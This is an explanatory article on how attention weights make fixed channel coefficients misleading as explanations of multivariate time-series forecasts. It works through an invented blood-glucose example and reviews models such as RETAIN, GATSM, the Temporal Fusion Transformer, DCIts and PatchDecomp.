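# Fixed channel coefficients as explanations of forecasts when attention weights change with the input

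## How attention and linear coefficients combine in a forecast

A forecasting model estimates the future value of a quantity from past measurements, often from several series at once. A model of urban air quality, for example, may combine past pollution readings with temperature and wind speed. At their core, some of these models multiply each series by a fixed number, called its linear coefficient, add up the products at each past time step, and then take a weighted average over the time steps. The coefficients stay the same for every forecast, but the models calculate new weights for the average, called attention weights, from each input.

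Developers often show users the fixed coefficients as the explanation of the forecast. On this reading, a negative coefficient for insulin means that insulin lowers the predicted glucose, and a larger negative coefficient means a larger drop. Part of the appeal is that the explanation requires no separate tool. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which analyse a finished model from outside, from inherently interpretable models, and counts attention-based models as inherently interpretable. Newer forecasters also divide predictions into parts that users can interpret. For example, *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) builds each forecast by adding up contributions from short stretches of the input and plots those contributions for the user.

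### Channels, windows and a running case

Blood glucose makes a good running example because most people know roughly how the inputs should affect it. Carbohydrate in a meal raises glucose and insulin lowers it. People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin of their own and have to inject or infuse it. A sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, and a forecast gives the wearer time to eat something or take a correcting dose of insulin before the level leaves the safe range. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026), the usual inputs are past glucose, carbohydrate and insulin doses taken with meals, and forecasts 30 and 60 minutes ahead have become the standard for comparing models.

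Each of this forecaster's three input series is a channel. The window is the stretch of past time steps that the model uses to make one forecast. When a new sensor reading arrives, the oldest one drops out of the window and the model makes a new forecast. The value of channel c at time step t is x_(t,c).

### The basic model

The simplest model with both ingredients starts by collapsing the channels at each time step into one number:

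v_t = Σ_c w_c x_(t,c)

Here w_c is the channel coefficient. The model learns it in training and then applies it to channel c at every time step of every window. The result, v_t, is the value of time step t.

Separately, the model computes a score e_t for each time step from the input. The scoring rule can be a single multiplication or a whole neural network. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

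a_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_s exp(e_s)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one, so a_t is time step t's share of the average. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which scores of 0, −1 and −2 produce shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Multiplying the three scores by ten widens those differences and raises the largest share to 99.995%.

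The forecast is the weighted average of the values plus a constant b:

forecast = b + Σ_t a_t v_t

Writing out v_t gives the form on which the rest of the argument depends:

forecast = b + Σ_t Σ_c a_t w_c x_(t,c)

In this expression, the effective coefficient of x_(t,c), the number that multiplies it, is a_t w_c, not w_c alone. Multiplying this coefficient by the input value gives that input's contribution, and the contributions plus b add up exactly to the forecast. Published architectures add further layers to this expression, but the distinction between w_c and a_t w_c exists even without them.

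### One forecast by hand

Suppose training has produced coefficients of 1 for glucose, −20 for insulin (in mg/dL per unit) and 2 for carbohydrate (in mg/dL per gram), with b = 10. Suppose also a simple scoring rule in which each time step's score is half its number of insulin units. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and have no clinical meaning. The window covers three readings, and the wearer ate a small meal and took two units of insulin five minutes ago.

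| Time step | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin (units) | Carbohydrate (g) | Value v_t | Score e_t | Attention weight a_t | a_t × v_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes ago | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 0.212 | 30 |
| 5 minutes ago | 150 | 2 | 40 | 190 | 1 | 0.576 | 109 |
| Now | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 0.212 | 34 |

The value of the middle step is 150 − 20 × 2 + 2 × 40 = 190. Its attention weight is exp(1) divided by exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(0), or 2.718 / 4.718. The last column sums to 173, and adding the constant gives a forecast of 183 mg/dL.

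The same total of 183 can be split by channel into 150 from glucose, 46 from carbohydrate, −23 from insulin and the constant of 10. The insulin figure is two units times an effective coefficient of about −11.5, which is the attention weight of 0.576 times the channel coefficient of −20. So the model did not multiply the dose by the −20 that a user would see beside "insulin". Because the attention weights sum to one, the effective coefficients of insulin at the three time steps (−4.2, −11.5 and −4.2) sum to −20, apart from rounding. The −20 is therefore spread over the whole window, and the attention weights determine how much of it applies at the step where the dose occurred.

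Attention weights don't measure contributions either. Dive into Deep Learning points out that an item with a large weight but a value of zero adds nothing to the sum and leaves less weight for the other items. In the glucose window, the current reading gets 21% of the attention but contributes nothing through insulin because the dose at that step is zero.

### What makes an ordinary regression coefficient readable

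Linear regression is also additive but has no attention weights. Its forecast is a constant plus a sum of terms β_j x_j, where β_j is the coefficient of input j. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why people can read such a model directly. The inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives a positive or negative contribution of its input, and the contributions add without interfering with one another. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, note that in a linear model without interaction terms, raising input j by one unit changes the prediction by β_j, whatever the values of the other inputs.

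Even this reading has conditions. The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* stresses that a coefficient describes a change in one input while the others stay constant. In its wage example, pay rises with age in the raw data, but the age coefficient is negative when education and experience are held constant. Coefficients in different units, such as per year and per gram, are not comparable in size. Correlated inputs can also make coefficients unstable. When the tutorial refits the model on different portions of the data, the age and experience coefficients have opposite signs, but which one is positive varies, because the two inputs move together and their effects cannot easily be separated. Coefficients also describe the fitted model, which may misrepresent the real-world causes.

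All of these cautions also apply to a model with attention, which adds another difficulty. The channels are still real measurements and the contributions still add up, but the multiplier can now change with the input because a_t depends on the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider the general case, in which every coefficient may depend on the input, and conclude that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They propose a training penalty that pushes the model to behave, near each input, like a linear model with the coefficients it displays.

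*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates global coefficients, which all inputs share, from local ones, which are specific to each input. The basic attention forecaster multiplies a global coefficient, w_c, by a local one, a_t. Since a_t lies between zero and one, the effective coefficient always has the sign of w_c. This restriction may make the fixed coefficient a safer explanation than a fully input-dependent one, depending on what the user wants to know.

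### Three questions a user may ask

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, using a bank of questions that users might ask a system. Three of the bank's categories are enough to distinguish the ways to read a coefficient: why the system gave this prediction, what it would predict if an input were different, and how it works overall.

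The list of contributions explains why the glucose forecast is 183: 150 from glucose, 46 from carbohydrate, −23 from insulin, and the constant. In the basic model, these add up exactly to the forecast. The size of each contribution depends on the starting point, which is zero here but an average input in other conventions. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) derives the second version for a small linear glucose model, where insulin's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the dose and the average dose. With a coefficient of −20 and an average dose of half a unit, a two-unit dose would contribute −30 on that convention and −40 when counted from zero, although the model and its forecast are the same in both cases.

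Suppose a user wants to know what the forecast would have been with three units of insulin instead of two. In a linear regression, the extra unit would change the forecast by β_j. In the attention model, neither the coefficient of −20 nor the effective coefficient of −11.5, which is the more careful choice, gives the change, because the extra unit also raises the score of the middle time step from 1 to 1.5. The higher score shifts the attention weights of all three steps, which changes the contributions of glucose and carbohydrate even though their values stay the same. The user has to run the model again to get the new forecast.

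The coefficient of −20 helps explain how the model treats insulin in general, because it is the one number about insulin that holds for every window. But the general rule consists of both that coefficient and the scoring rule, and the display usually leaves out the scoring rule.

In linear regression, one coefficient is enough to answer all of these questions, which is probably why people seldom separate them. Research on explanation methods does. Liao and colleagues match the why question to methods that show how each feature contributed to a prediction, and the what-if question to methods that vary a feature and record the result. A later catalogue, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), also has separate entries for which features influenced a prediction and how the prediction changes with each feature. Scholbeck and colleagues observe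 that most explanation methods deal with the level of a prediction, while their own method deals with changes in it.

Prendin and colleagues trained two neural networks on data from one patient with diabetes. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the networks' typical errors were almost identical, at 21.43 and 21.67 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate network predicted that insulin raises glucose. The likely cause is that people inject insulin when they eat, in proportion to the meal, so large doses in the training data are followed by rises in glucose. The other network first converted doses and meals into estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body, and it got the direction right. The researchers then put each network inside a dosing tool that tries candidate doses and picks the one whose forecast is closest to 120 mg/dL, with a penalty for large doses. Across five periods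 after meals, the tool with the wrong-signed network never recommended a correction dose. With the other network, median simulated time in the healthy range rose from 60.9% to 80.7%. Five simulated periods from one patient are limited evidence about treatment, and neither network uses attention weights or fixed channel coefficients. But the case shows that a model with a good error score can still be wrong about what would happen if an input changed.

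### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it looks right to a human reader and faithful if it correctly represents how the model reached its output. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing about how the system computed it.

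A coefficient of −20 for insulin is highly plausible because it agrees with physiology that any clinician already knows. It would look equally convincing beside a model whose forecasts rose with every extra unit. Conversely, a faithful explanation of the wrong-signed network in the dosing study would state that insulin raises the forecast, which is implausible but very useful to anyone choosing between the two networks. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They also regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and their example is attention, which was given that label before later work cast doubt on it.

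They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation might be accurate enough for some tasks or some regions of the input and not for others. This applies here because a coefficient could describe the model well on windows with steady attention weights and badly on others. Measuring the degree is harder. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary between tasks and models. In forecasting, Khadem and colleagues warn that the apparent importance of an input may depend on its time lag, the surrounding readings and its correlation with other inputs.

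The basic attention model's formula is fully known, so readers can check directly that the contributions add up to 183. The open question is under what conditions the sign and size of the fixed coefficient w_c match the change in the forecast when channel c changes and the model recalculates its attention weights.

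## How published models turn their weights into explanations

The basic attention model has one fixed coefficient per channel and one attention weight per time step. Published models combine coefficients and attention weights in more complex ways, and most of them report an effective coefficient or a contribution, recomputed for each window, rather than a fixed coefficient.

### Contributions with the attention held still

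The oldest of these models, RETAIN, predicts disease rather than a measured quantity, but its explanation formula also applies to forecasting. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) used it to predict heart failure from 18 months of medical records, with data on 3,884 patients who developed the condition and 28,903 who did not. Each time step is a visit, and each channel is a medical code for a diagnosis, drug or procedure. The channel's value is one if the visit's record contains the code and zero otherwise.

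The model makes its prediction in five steps:

1. A fixed matrix E turns the codes of visit t into a list of 128 numbers, v_t = E x_t. Each code c has its own column in the matrix, E_c, and v_t is the sum of the columns of the codes present.
2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory along, goes through the visits from the latest to the earliest and scores each one. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights α_t, which play the part of a_t in the basic model.
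3. A second recurrent network produces another list of 128 numbers for each visit, β_t, all between −1 and 1.
4. The model multiplies β_t and v_t entry by entry (written β_t ⊙ v_t), multiplies the result by α_t, and adds up over all visits.
5. Fixed output weights u and a constant b turn this sum into a single score, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability.

Because v_t is a sum of columns, it is possible to write the score as a sum over individual codes:

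score = b + Σ_t Σ_c α_t [u · (β_t ⊙ E_c)] x_(t,c)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Everything in front of x_(t,c) is the effective coefficient, which Choi and colleagues call the contribution coefficient. When a code is present, its input value is one, so the coefficient equals the contribution.

If every entry of β_t were one, the square bracket would reduce to u · E_c, a fixed number for each code, and RETAIN would have the form of the basic model. But the second network recalculates β_t for every patient and visit, and the entries of β_t can be negative. A code therefore has no fixed coefficient in RETAIN, and even the sign of its effective coefficient can differ between patients, which cannot happen in the basic model.

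To justify the formula, Choi and colleagues describe "keeping α and β values fixed" while examining how the predicted probability changes with the inputs. The formula thus defines contributions as if attention stayed fixed, although their own example shows that RETAIN's attention changes with the input. For one patient with heart failure, RETAIN gave a risk of 24.7%, with large contributions from recent heart-related codes and small ones from earlier skin problems. The researchers then added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the later visits and ran the model again. The drugs received negative contributions, and the risk fell to 21.7%. The positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also fell. Because the record of those diagnoses had not changed, only α_t and β_t in the formula could have caused that drop.

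The drop from 24.7% to 21.7% is about 0.17 in the score before the logistic function, the scale on which contributions add up. That figure includes the two drugs' own contributions and the changes in all the other contributions, so a user who reads only the bars for the two drugs misses part of their effect on the prediction. Choi and colleagues conclude that suitable medication can help lower the patient's risk, but one rerun on one patient shows only how the model responds.

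Reversing the order of the same patient's visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%. The heart-related codes, now early in the record, still contributed positively, but less. Their columns in E had not changed, so the same diagnosis had a different effective coefficient depending on when it occurred.

Some inputs affect the prediction but are assigned no contribution. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues give the two recurrent networks the date of each visit but leave it out of the embedding that enters the sum, which slightly improved accuracy. Dates influence every prediction by changing α_t and β_t, but the contribution formula has no term for them, so even a complete list of contributions would make dates appear to play no part.

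The design is attractive because it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Such models are commonly scored by the chance that they rank a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. RETAIN scored 87.05%, practically the same as an ordinary recurrent network (87.06%) and well above logistic regression on counts of codes (79.0%).

### RETAIN for blood glucose

In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020) adapted RETAIN to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead from three hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data. They trained personal models for six people with type 1 diabetes and six with type 2. Their main change to the mathematics was to drop the logistic function from the last step, so the contributions and the constant add up to the glucose forecast itself. They first rescaled each series to have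 a mean of zero, so a contribution is measured relative to an average reading, as in the second convention for the linear glucose model.

The typical error was 20.3 mg/dL for the type 1 group and 19.5 for the type 2 group, against 19.7 and 19.3 for a standard recurrent network. The model is slightly less accurate, but it gives the user a plot of contributions over time. In one example, the contribution of carbohydrate or insulin peaks at a meal or an injection, while the contribution of glucose is close to zero. De Bois and colleagues point out that α_t alone could not produce this pattern, because it gives all channels at a time step the same share. The second set of weights, β_t, lets the model favour one channel over another.

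That flexibility makes contributions harder to summarise. A channel can contribute positively in one forecast and negatively in the next, so its average may be close to zero even if it matters in both. Forecasts of high glucose also tend to have larger contributions and would dominate the average. De Bois and colleagues therefore divide the absolute size of each contribution by the sum of all absolute contributions to the same forecast:

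share of x_(t,c) = |contribution of x_(t,c)| / Σ_s Σ_d |contribution of x_(s,d)|

The result lies between zero and one and can be averaged safely, but it loses the sign. If insulin contributed −30 to one forecast and +30 to another, the average share would be large, but the reader would not learn that the direction had changed, and the direction is the most important part for a person deciding on a dose.

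On average, the shares of carbohydrate and insulin fell to almost zero for values older than about 40 minutes, and those of glucose did so for values older than about an hour. The maximum shares over all test forecasts showed the same pattern. De Bois and colleagues conclude that the model does not use values older than an hour, and they suspect that this explains its slightly larger errors. The formula does not establish that older values go unused, because they also pass through the two recurrent networks that produce α_t and β_t, and could affect the forecast there while their own contributions stay near zero. Showing that they have no effect would require changing them and running the model again.

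The paper also suggests that patients could use the explanations to understand the model's reasoning and adapt their behaviour. To adapt it, they would need to know how the forecast would change if the input changed, but the contributions are calculated assuming that the attention stays the same.

### A fixed curve for each channel

*Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) comes closest to showing the user a fixed coefficient. Its Generalized Additive Time Series Model (GATSM) builds on generalized additive models, which replace each coefficient of a linear regression with a curve. The effect of raising an input by one unit can vary along the curve, but the curve for one channel does not depend on the other channels, so developers can plot each one separately.

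GATSM learns one such curve, f_c, for each channel and applies it at every time step. It then combines the transformed values using several attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights that the model computes in parallel. For head k, a_(k,t) is the attention weight of time step t and w_(k,c) is a fixed coefficient for channel c. The forecast is

forecast = Σ_t Σ_c Σ_k a_(k,t) w_(k,c) f_c(x_(t,c))

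With a single head and straight lines instead of curves, this model is the same as the basic model without its constant. Kim and colleagues also trained a version with straight lines, which was less accurate than the one with curves on seven of their eight datasets. In both versions, the attention weights depend on the transformed values of all channels and the position of each time step.

Kim and colleagues take three explanations from this equation:

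- a_(k,t) is the importance of a time step.
- w_(k,c) f_c(x_(t,c)) is the time-independent contribution of a channel. It depends only on the channel's own value.
- a_(k,t) w_(k,c) f_c(x_(t,c)) is the time-dependent contribution, which includes the attention weight.

Only the time-dependent contributions add up to the forecast. The time-independent ones correspond to w_c x_(t,c) in the basic model and are on a different scale. In a window of 24 steps with equal attention, each step would contribute only one twenty-fourth of the plotted amount to the forecast.

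With several heads, a channel's plotted effect can have the opposite sign from its effect in the forecast. Kim and colleagues plot the sum of the time-independent contributions of all heads. Suppose a channel has coefficients of 3 in one head and −1 in another, so the plot shows a multiplier of 2. At a time step with attention weights of 0.1 and 0.6 in the two heads, the actual multiplier is 0.1 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.3. The sign differs even though all attention weights are positive and no coefficient has changed. This could not happen with one head, but automatic tuning selected eight heads for the air-quality data.

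The main illustration uses those data to predict the concentration of small airborne particles in Beijing from 24 time steps of nine pollution and weather series. Averaged over all windows, attention was highest at the beginning and end of the window, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the particle level depends on the initial and recent states. Some of the channel curves were surprising. The curve for sulphur dioxide began to fall once the reading exceeded 10, and the one for ozone once it exceeded 5, although high levels of both usually accompany bad air. As the wind strengthened, the predicted particle level fell until the wind reading reached 0.7 and then rose sharply, perhaps because strong winds bring dust.

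For the two gases, Kim and colleagues suggest that there were too few training examples at high values, or that other channels interfere. GATSM combines information from different channels only in its attention weights, which the curves do not include, so any interference must involve those weights.

The researchers plotted both kinds of contribution for a single window. The time-independent plot agreed with the curves. The four pollutant gases had positive relationships with their contributions, and temperature, pressure, dew point and wind speed had negative ones. The time-dependent plot differed slightly because it showed delays, with earlier values of the gases affecting later contributions. For instance, low sulphur dioxide around step 5 led to low contributions around step 13.

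This remark has two possible interpretations, and the formula printed with the plot fits neither perfectly. If the point at step 13 is the contribution of the reading at step 13, the earlier reading can only have affected it by changing the attention weights. If the point instead belongs to a prediction made at step 13, it may include the earlier reading directly. Either way, the plotted contribution does not depend on the current value alone. Kim and colleagues do not report changing the value at step 5 to test its effect, so the delay is only a pattern in the plot.

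Kim, Lee and Kim (2024) write in an appendix to the longer version of *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* that GATSM can show users its "exact decision-making process". They also warn that its interpretations do not necessarily reflect real-world causes. That warning concerns how the model relates to the world, but a user who reads only the curves also has an incomplete picture of the model itself.

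### Weights without a direction

Lim, Loeff and colleagues (2019) introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. The model forecasts several future time steps at once, and users see how much weight it gives to each variable and each past time step. It has no fixed channel coefficients to display.

At every time step, the model first turns each variable into a vector. A small neural network reads all of these vectors together, along with information that does not change over time, such as the identity of a shop. Softmax turns its output into one selection weight per variable. The model passes each variable's vector through a separate network, multiplies it by the selection weight and adds up the results:

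combined vector at step t = Σ_c s_(t,c) g_c(x_(t,c))

Here s_(t,c) is the selection weight for variable c, and g_c processes that variable. The networks stay fixed after training, but the selection weights change with the input. A variable's weight can change even if its own value does not, because the network that calculates the weight also takes the other variables as input.

Lim and colleagues summarise the weights by their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles over the test data. On grocery sales, past sales had the largest weight among the past inputs, with a median of 0.324 and a fairly narrow range of 0.304 to 0.353. Among inputs known in advance, the weight of local holidays ranged from 0.116 to 0.239, so it was about twice as large for some forecasts as for others, which could not be seen from a single average. But a user cannot learn from the percentiles which circumstances make the weight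 large.

Selection weights also don't show the direction of an effect. They are positive and sum to one, so a median weight of 0.220 for national holidays is compatible with holidays raising sales, lowering them, or doing both at different times. The information about direction is in the processed vector, which further layers transform before it reaches the forecast, so no simple formula converts a selection weight into a contribution.

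The model's attention over time steps has a similar limitation, although Lim and colleagues made it easier to read. In an ordinary Transformer, each attention head has its own version of the values, so the same attention weight can mean different things in different heads. In their model, all heads share one set of values. The average of the heads' attention weights, unlike the summed weights in GATSM, is therefore the weight that multiplies the shared value at each time step.

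These averaged weights can change a great deal between windows. Lim and colleagues studied forecasts of S&P 500 volatility from 2001 to 2015. For each date they measured the distance between the current attention pattern and the average one, and found that it rose in volatile periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. The model spread its attention evenly over the past in calm periods but concentrated on sharp changes of trend in turbulent ones. A static profile would therefore describe the model worst in a crisis, when users would presumably look at the explanation most closely.

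### New coefficients for every window

Some recent models give up fixed coefficients entirely and let a neural network write a new linear equation for each window. Barić and Horvatić (2026), in *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, describe such a model, called DCIts. To forecast one of the series, it computes

forecast = Σ_t Σ_c F_(t,c) C_(t,c) x_(t,c)

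DCIts multiplies the outputs of two networks to get each effective coefficient. The Focuser uses the window to produce F_(t,c), a number between zero and one that can nearly switch off an input. The Modeler produces C_(t,c), which can be positive or negative. With five series and a window of ten steps, DCIts calculates 50 coefficients for each series it forecasts, or 250 in all, and recalculates them for the next window.

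Barić and Horvatić contrast these coefficients with attention weights, which usually have no sign and only indicate relevance. Their coefficients show the source, time lag, direction and strength of each influence, and the model computes the forecast directly from them, which is an advantage over selection weights. But a coefficient of −11 for insulin in one window may not hold in the next window, or in the same window with a different dose, because the networks would calculate a new coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's objection to unconstrained input-dependent coefficients applies here, because DCIts is trained to forecast well without their penalty for coefficients that change too quickly.

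An optional extension also lets the network recalculate the constant for each window. An input could then raise the forecast by raising the constant, and the explanation would not attribute the increase to that input.

The published summaries simplify the coefficients further. One summary adds up their absolute values over all time lags to show how strongly each series affects another, which removes the sign. Many plots show averages over five training runs and leave out coefficients that vary too much from run to run. The test series came from known equations, most of them with constant coefficients, and the averages for these were often close to the true values. For a system with two different regimes, Barić and Horvatić reported the coefficients of each regime separately. With real data, a user would not usually know in advance how to separate the regimes.

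A related idea starts from attention itself. In a Transformer, each time step has a query, a key and a value, three vectors that the model computes from the input with fixed matrices. Ordinary attention compares the query of the current step with the key of each past step, applies softmax, and uses the results to weight the values. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the output at step t is

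o_t = Σ_i (q_t · k_i) v_i

Lu and Yang (2025), in *Linear Transformers as VAR Models*, observe that the same products can be grouped differently. The result has the form of a vector autoregression, a classical model that forecasts several series by multiplying their past values by a fixed matrix for each lag:

o_t = Σ_i A_(t,i) k_i, with A_(t,i) = v_i q_tᵀ

In this version the keys count as the observations, and A_(t,i) is a matrix of effective coefficients that changes with the input. The vectors in the second formula are columns, and the superscript T turns a column into a row.

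In a single channel with a query of 2, a key of 3 and a value of 5, linear attention gives the past step a weight of 2 × 3 = 6 and multiplies it by the value to get 30. Lu and Yang's version regroups the product, multiplying a coefficient of 5 × 2 = 10 by the key, which also gives 30. The forecast is the same, but the "coefficient" is 6 in linear attention and 10 in Lu and Yang's version.

The key and the value both come from the same past reading. If that reading doubles and the query stays the same, the key becomes 6 and the value 10, so the product rises to 2 × 6 × 10 = 120. A user who kept the coefficient at 10 would expect 60. The term contains the square of the reading, but writing it as a coefficient times an observation shows the reading only once.

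When Lu and Yang stack several layers, a past step can also influence the output through the steps in between, so they write the total coefficient as a sum over all routes. With three layers, there are 66 routes between two steps that are ten steps apart. A standard Transformer does not allow such a sum, because normalisation and additional networks between the attention layers break the chain of matrices. Lu and Yang therefore rearranged the layers to keep the autoregressive form. Their coefficients are exact for a given window, but few users could check 66 routes by hand.

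### Contributions of whole patches

PatchDecomp, which forecasts by adding up contributions from short stretches of the input called patches, avoids the problem of many small coefficients by explaining patches instead of single readings. Tomioka and Yoshimura used 24-hour patches for electricity prices, so that a user can read a contribution as "yesterday's prices" or "tomorrow's expected demand".

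The contributions add up exactly because the model encodes each patch separately, uses attention only once, and then applies only linear operations. Each patch's encoded vector therefore adds a separate term to the forecast. The encoding is not linear, so a channel has no fixed coefficient, and the user sees contributions rather than multipliers. In a forecast for the Belgian market, the most important contributions came from the latest day of prices and from the expected demand and generation for the day ahead.

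As in RETAIN, the sum is exact only for the attention weights of that window. All patches share the same softmax, so a change in one can alter the contributions of the others. Patches of the same series also depend on each other because the model first rescales each series by its mean and standard deviation within the window. An unusual reading changes both statistics and therefore the encoding of every patch of that series.

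PatchDecomp assigns no contribution to information that does not vary over time, such as a product category. It adds this information to the code of every patch before the encoding, so the effect cannot be separated afterwards. Tomioka and Yoshimura list this as a problem for future work. The heat maps that summarise the contributions use absolute values, so they do not show the sign, but the detailed charts do.

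Of these models, only GATSM displays something that stays the same for a channel in every window, and this is a curve unless its developers restrict it to a straight line. The other displays depend on the window, and none of them includes the effect an input has by changing the weights or coefficients.

| Model | Fixed coefficient on display? | Effective coefficient or contribution on display? | What the display leaves out |
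|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN (Choi and colleagues) | No | Both, for each code at each visit | How codes change α and β; any effect of visit dates |
| RETAIN for glucose (De Bois and colleagues) | No | Contributions; absolute shares in the averages | How readings change α and β; the sign, in the averages |
| GATSM (Kim and colleagues) | Yes, as a curve for each channel | Contributions, in the time-dependent plots | Attention, in the curves; how inputs change the attention, in the contributions |
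| Temporal Fusion Transformer (Lim and colleagues) | No | Neither, only selection and attention weights | Direction and size of effects; all later layers |
| DCIts (Barić and Horvatić) | No | Effective coefficients with a sign | How the window changes the coefficients; the sign, in the summaries |
| Linear attention as a vector autoregression (Lu and Yang) | No | Effective coefficients, as matrices | That each coefficient depends on the reading it multiplies |
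| PatchDecomp (Tomioka and Yoshimura) | No | Contributions of patches | How patches change each other's contributions; inputs that do not vary over time |

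## How one input changes a forecast by two paths

In the glucose example, an extra unit of insulin changes the value of its time step, which affects the forecast even with the attention weights held fixed. This is the value path. The extra insulin also changes the attention weights, which affects the forecast through the attention path. The total effect combines both paths.

### Deriving the two paths

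For a very small change, calculus separates the two paths exactly. Suppose the reading of channel c at step s rises slightly, and let g_t be the rate at which the score of step t responds. The forecast is b + Σ_t a_t v_t, so the product rule gives one term for the change in the values and one for the change in the attention weights:

d forecast / d x_(s,c) = a_s w_c + Σ_t v_t (d a_t / d x_(s,c))

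The first term is short because the reading enters only one value, v_s, where its multiplier is w_c. The second term needs the derivative of softmax:

d a_t / d x_(s,c) = a_t (g_t − ḡ), with ḡ = Σ_r a_r g_r

Here ḡ is the average response of the scores, weighted by attention. A step gains attention only if its score rises faster than this average. Since the weights must still sum to one, the gains and losses cancel, so subtracting the same number from every value changes nothing. The convenient number to subtract is v̄ = Σ_t a_t v_t, the attention-weighted mean of the values, which equals the forecast without its constant. The result is

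d forecast / d x_(s,c) = a_s w_c + Σ_t a_t (g_t − ḡ)(v_t − v̄)

The first term is the value path, and its multiplier is the effective coefficient. The sum is the attention path. It is a covariance between the values and the changes in the scores, with each step weighted by its attention. It is positive when attention moves towards steps with high values and negative when it moves towards steps with low values.

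*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the same two parts for a Transformer's attention layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces the attention path further back, to the queries and keys that produce each score. Explanations based on ordinary gradients include both parts automatically. For example, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) derives the gradient of a regional weather forecast through both the attention weights and the values. Choi and colleagues define RETAIN's contribution coefficient with attention fixed, so it includes only the value path.

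The formula becomes much simpler if each step's score is a weighted sum of its own readings, e_t = Σ_c u_c x_(t,c), or u · x_t for short. The number u_c is channel c's scoring coefficient. Changing a reading at step s then changes only the score of step s, at the rate u_c, and the derivative is

d forecast / d x_(s,c) = a_s [w_c + u_c (v_s − v̄)]

The insulin example has this form, with a scoring coefficient of 0.5. The dose belongs to a step with a value of 190, which is 17 above the attention-weighted mean of 173. The total effect is therefore 0.576 × (−20 + 0.5 × 17), or about −6.6 mg/dL per unit, compared with −11.5 for the value path alone.

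These rates apply to a tiny change in the dose. With one extra unit, rerunning the model gives a forecast of 174 instead of 183, a drop of 9.2. The drop is larger than 6.6 because the derivative changes as the dose grows. The value of the dose's step falls towards the mean, and the attention path cancels less of the value path.

The attention path has no effect if u_c is zero, because the channel then cannot change the scores. It also has no effect if every step has the same value, because a weighted average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves the corresponding statement for Transformers.

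Concentrated attention also nearly closes the path through the attention weights. If one step holds nearly all the weight, v̄ is nearly equal to that step's value and all other steps have weights close to zero, so the product a_s (v_s − v̄) is small at every step. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the same effect in Transformers, where gradients always pass through the values but stop passing through the attention weights once attention concentrates on one item.

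A large change to an input can have a large effect even where the derivative is small, so testing only small changes can miss it. If two steps have attention scores of 0 and 10, the lower-scoring step gets 0.005% of the attention. Raising its score by 1 increases its share to only 0.012%, but raising it by 20 gives the step nearly all of the attention.

### When the sign reverses

Dividing the total effect by the value path shows how far the simple reading is off:

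total effect / value path = 1 + (u_c / w_c)(v_s − v̄)

If the second term is positive, the input has a larger effect than its effective coefficient indicates. If the term is between −1 and 0, the effect is smaller but has the expected sign. If it is below −1, the sign reverses. For a channel with positive w_c and u_c, this happens when the value of the step is more than w_c / u_c below the attention-weighted mean. Raising the input still raises the value of its own step, but it also shifts attention to that step, whose value is low enough that the forecast falls.

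For insulin, w_c is −20 and u_c is 0.5, so a small increase in the dose raises the forecast if the value of its step is more than 40 above the mean. With the 40 g meal, the difference was 17. If the wearer had eaten 100 g of carbohydrate instead, the value of the step would be 310, the mean 242 and the difference 68. The forecast would then be 252 mg/dL for two units of insulin and 257 mg/dL for three.

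The third unit of insulin changes insulin's contribution from −23 to −41, which lowers the forecast by 18. But it also raises the attention weight of the step with the meal from 0.58 to 0.69. This increases carbohydrate's contribution from 115 to 138, which adds 23 to the forecast, so the forecast rises overall.

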